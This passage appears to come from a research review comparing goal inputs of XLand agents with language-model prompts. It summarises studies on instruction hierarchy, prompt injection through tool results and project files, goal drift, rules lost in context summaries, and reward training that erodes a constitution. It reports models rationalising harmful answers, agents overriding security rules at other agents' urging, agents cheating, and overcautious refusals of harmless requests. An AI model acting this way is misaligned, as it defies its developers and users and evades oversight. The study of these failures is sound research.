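The largest loss came from imitation, so reward is not the only cause. Some of the other changes were very small. For the smallest general model, training on reward alone lowered the instruction-following rate from 10.00 to 9.52 per cent, or two problems out of 420. The losses were fairly consistent across the four models, but all four followed few instructions to begin with.

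The bonus in the last row rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside the proper tags, not for obeying the user. The bonus recovered most of the loss in Qwen2.5-7B but had almost no effect on the two models specialised for mathematics.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, attributes such losses to ties in reward. If a correct answer earns 1 whether or not it contains commas, the reward doesn't favour either version. A bonus of 0.01 for obeying the instruction would make obedience the only best choice, while the same bonus for some other feature could favour disobedience. Xu proves that if the reward changes by at most δ, the value of each action under the best policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, though even a small change in reward can still switch which action is best.

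A tie doesn't explain why the models moved away from obedience instead of drifting at random. Part of the reason may be that following instructions made the mathematics harder. Qwen3-14B solved 71.43 per cent of the problems without the extra instructions and 64.29 per cent with them. If training had included such instructions but rewarded only the answers, ignoring the instructions might have earned more reward.

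The length of the reasoning may matter too. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the maximum length of a model's answers during reward training. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text), the model followed every instruction in 19.05 per cent of cases, up from 17.14 per cent before training. With a limit of about 8,000, the rate fell to 14.29 per cent, while accuracy in mathematics was higher, at 39.82 instead of 28.73 per cent.

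In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained models on a reward for certain behaviour, then gave them a written constitution that told them to do the opposite. They found that the longer the models had trained, the less they followed the constitution.

In the mathematics tests, though, Fu and colleagues easily recovered some of the lost instruction-following without retraining the model. They repeated the instruction at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer. Qwen3-32B then followed every instruction in 59.29 per cent of cases, up from 43.81 per cent, but solved fewer of the problems. Because its weights were unchanged, at least some of its failures came from where the instruction stood in the text and not from a fixed tendency to ignore it.

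## How does a goal input differ from a language model's prompt?

A language model's instructions are part of a long text, along with documents, other people's requests and the model's own earlier output. Repeating an instruction just before the answer made Qwen3-32B follow it more often. An XLand agent's goal formula can't gain or lose influence in this way, because it enters the network through a separate input at every step.

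| Feature | Goal input of an XLand agent | Prompt of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of instructions | One formula | As many as fit in the text |
| Author | The experimenter | The developer, the user and anyone whose text the model reads |
| Source of its meaning | The reward rule | Ordinary language, learned in pretraining and adjusted by later training |
| When it arrives | At every step | Often once, before a growing record of events |
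| What competes with it | Training habits | Other instructions, the record so far, and values from training |

A goal formula can combine several conditions, but it can't represent a conflict between two people's instructions. Suppose one person wants the agent to hold the yellow cube and another wants it not to. If x is 1 when the agent holds the cube and 0 otherwise, joining their wishes with "and" gives a reward of min(x, 1 − x), which is always 0. Joining them with "or" gives max(x, 1 − x), which is always 1. Either way, the agent never has to decide whom to obey. A designer could add a second slot for the second person, but would then need a reward rule to determine whose formula counts.

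The reward rule also leaves no room for interpretation. In XLand, "near" means within one metre because that is what the rule checks. A language model told to keep a report "near" 500 words has to judge how much leeway it has, and its judgment can depend on the rest of the prompt.

### Which instruction counts

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts that combine text from up to three parties. The developer of an application writes a system message, the user types requests, and third parties contribute text through web pages, emails and other tool outputs. Markers in the text separate these messages but don't by themselves make the model prioritize some over others. An email assistant that gives every message the same weight may forward the whole inbox to a stranger if an incoming email contains an instruction to do so.

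Researchers at OpenAI propose that system messages should outrank users, and users should outrank third parties. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that sells cars should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do this with two kinds of example.

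1. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
2. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it could not continue.

Robustness to attacks rose by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent for types of attack left out of training. The model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Explaining the ranking in the system message without the extra training worked much less well, so the rule for reading prompts had to be trained into the model's weights. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels.

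### When two instructions claim the whole task

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. In "summarise this paper in exactly three bullets", the summary is the goal and the three bullets are a constraint. They found that existing training sets from OpenAI and Nvidia paired constraints with constraints or with goals, but never paired two conflicting goals.

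To fill the gap, they wrote pairs of instructions that each treat the other as raw material. In one pair, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags. The user's message tells the model to swap the capital and small letters in the system message. If T_s and T_u are the two operations, and s and u are the two messages, then

correct answer = T_s(u)

wrong answer = T_u(s)

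A short program computes both answers, so no human or model has to judge them. The researchers made 9,544 such pairs and trained two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, to prefer the correct answer. They then tested the models on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, including safety rules and instructions hidden in tool results. They scored each model by dividing its performance with a conflict by its performance on the same task without one. A model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time normally and 40 per cent under conflict scores 50 per cent.

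| Comparison | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-goal training against no extra training | +34.3 points | +19.4 points |
| Goal-goal pairs added to 6,306 older examples, against the older examples alone | +18.0 points | +10.5 points |
| Average change on tasks without conflict, goal-goal training alone | +1.7 points | −1.1 points |

In one test, the user asked only for an analysis of a project, but the project's instructions file contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it. After training, the model summarised the project and asked the user before installing anything. Some scores rose above 100 per cent, meaning a model did better with a conflict present than without one, which suggests it had become too defensive. The researchers did not try attacks designed against the trained models.

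In the notation π(a | s, g), these models had to learn which text was the goal g and which was part of the situation s. An XLand agent's design fixes this distinction in advance. Its formula arrives through the goal input and everything else through the camera, so the agent can't mistake an object in the world for a goal. An agent with a single goal input therefore can't face a conflict between two goals unless it reads free text.

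A sentence in the goal input might contain two incompatible requests or report what somebody else wants. Text can also reach the agent through its camera. A household robot built on a pretrained model of images and text might read a note on the fridge that says "throw away the milk" while carrying out a command to put the milk in the fridge. Whether it would treat the note as an instruction depends on its training. Language-model agents already make the mistake of treating text as authoritative when it isn't. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

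### Does the goal last?

A goal in a prompt also competes with later input for influence over the agent's behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over a long run. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio. The system message told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the available shares forced a choice between the two. The agents then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no direct order to switch.

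The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. An agent that spends 80 per cent of its budget on suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the system message simply stated the goal, four models of the time scored 0.51 to 0.93 with profit as the goal and 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only one greatly reduced the drift.

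In another experiment, the agents had instructions in their system message to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, which they found harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and its small lapses came from failing to sell old shares rather than buying the wrong ones.

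Arike and colleagues then tested whether the agents drifted because the goal was too far back in the context. They replaced the detour with one long message that repeated a single token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were copying patterns from their earlier replies, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. This copying resembles a habit learned in training, but it forms during the run and disappears when the agent starts fresh.

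Newer models drift less under ordinary pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test with models from 2025 and the older GPT-4o mini, and all except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the stated goal. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents only had to sort patients, most models recovered well.

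Menon and colleagues also ran a test much like XLand's goal swap. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system message to ask for lower emissions, left the rest of the record unchanged, and ran the models for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched.

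In this test, some language models followed a new goal less readily than the XLand agents did. An XLand agent's memory never contained its formula, whereas these models could read 15 steps of their own trading for profit. The rewrite also left no sign of a change, so a model might have taken that record as evidence of what it was supposed to do.

A model that correctly put the system message above a user's request could still drift. When the system message asked for profit and a user asked for lower emissions, the Gemini models mostly followed the user, yet they had switched without trouble when the system message changed. Qwen3-235B followed the system message more often than most other models, but it was among the most prone to drift.

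An agent can also lose part of its prompt during a long run. When the text nears the model's length limit, the software usually has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. The goal and the work survived because the agents could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the prompt.

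Summaries in real coding sessions showed a similar difference. They dropped 6.2 per cent of users' statements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues caution that the cheating in their own runs began before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. An agent that receives its goal again at every step would not lose it through summarising.

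### The prompt against trained values

A model keeps the values it acquires in training even if a summary of its context leaves them out. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models by replacing their context with deliberately short summaries. Violations then rose by 50 percentage points for company policies that appeared only in the context, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for norms that the models already held from training, such as protecting private data.

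Trained values can also override a prompt that is still in place. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a rule in the system prompt. One rule told the agent to reuse an earlier login check for speed, while comments in the code gave security reasons for checking again. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. When the rule favored security and the comments favored speed, it drifted little from the rule.

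Some of the comments looked like official notices, so an agent might reasonably have taken them for newer instructions. That alone wouldn't explain why GPT-5 mini yielded to comments favouring security but not to those favouring speed. The pattern varied between models, and Grok Code Fast 1 gave up a privacy rule when comments argued that raw data was more useful.

A trained value, such as a preference for security, is stored in the weights, and so is a habit like loading a mug into the dishwasher. But the habit depends on a familiar scene, while the preference can affect any request the model understands to be about security.

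Further reward can work against a trained value. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on a written constitution that included a rule against helping with serious harm. They used three versions: one gave no reason for its rules, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from a broader value. All three were part of training, so the study compares kinds of trained character, not character with a prompt.

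The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the same model without one. After 120 steps the rates were about equal, and the reasons given in the constitution made little difference.

The constitution did change how the models explained their answers. In 92 per cent of the harmful answers, their written reasoning claimed that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The figure was 34 per cent for the model without a constitution. Howe and Carroll saw similar reasoning when the constitution was in the prompt, so models can reinterpret a rule written in words whether or not it is in the prompt, while an XLand agent can't narrow the meaning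 of "hold the purple sphere" in this way.

Putting the constitution back into the prompt did not bring refusals close to their earlier level. Repeating the instruction had helped Qwen3-32B, but Fu and colleagues had not rewarded that model for disobeying, whereas Khursheed and colleagues directly rewarded breaking the rule. Their experiment used one model and a deliberately artificial reward, so the result may not carry over to larger systems.

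### A difference of degree or of kind?

One can argue that goal inputs and prompts differ only in degree. Both fit π(a | s, g), and each feature in the table can change gradually. A designer can replace the formula with a sentence, let several people write it, and keep a longer history, with no obvious point at which the goal input becomes a prompt. The failures are also similar. Some language models kept trading for profit after their goal had changed, much as robots kept doing the usual task.

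The argument that goal inputs and prompts differ in kind rests on pretraining. An XLand symbol means nothing to the agent until reward connects it to the world, and a formula outside the set of known conditions can't be expressed. A language model learns what words mean before it is rewarded for obeying them. This probably explains why training on English text puzzles helped Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues' models handle tool use and conflicts in other languages. But Hill and colleagues' agent, which learned its words from scratch, also handled new negations better after training on more of them, so more varied training can provide some of the same benefit as pretraining.

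Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are some evidence against the view that pretraining makes the difference. π0.5 is built on a model trained on a great deal of text, yet when given a counterfactual instruction, it usually did the familiar task instead. The underlying model may well have interpreted the words correctly, but training on demonstrations had not made π0.5's movements depend on them reliably.

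The SIMA 2 agent is hard to reconcile with the opposite view. *SIMA 2* gives examples of it following commands in languages missing from its game training, which show how much it depends on pretraining. But its commands still work much like a goal input, since it tends to act on the latest one.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Pretraining seems to make a difference in kind to what an instruction can mean, because it gives meaning to sentences that no reward rule or demonstration covered. How far those sentences control behaviour is a matter of degree and depends on later training, in both VLAs and chatbots. A sign inside a game that contradicts the user's command would test both understanding and control in SIMA 2. If the agent obeyed the sign, it would have understood the words but wrongly treated text in the game world as its goal.
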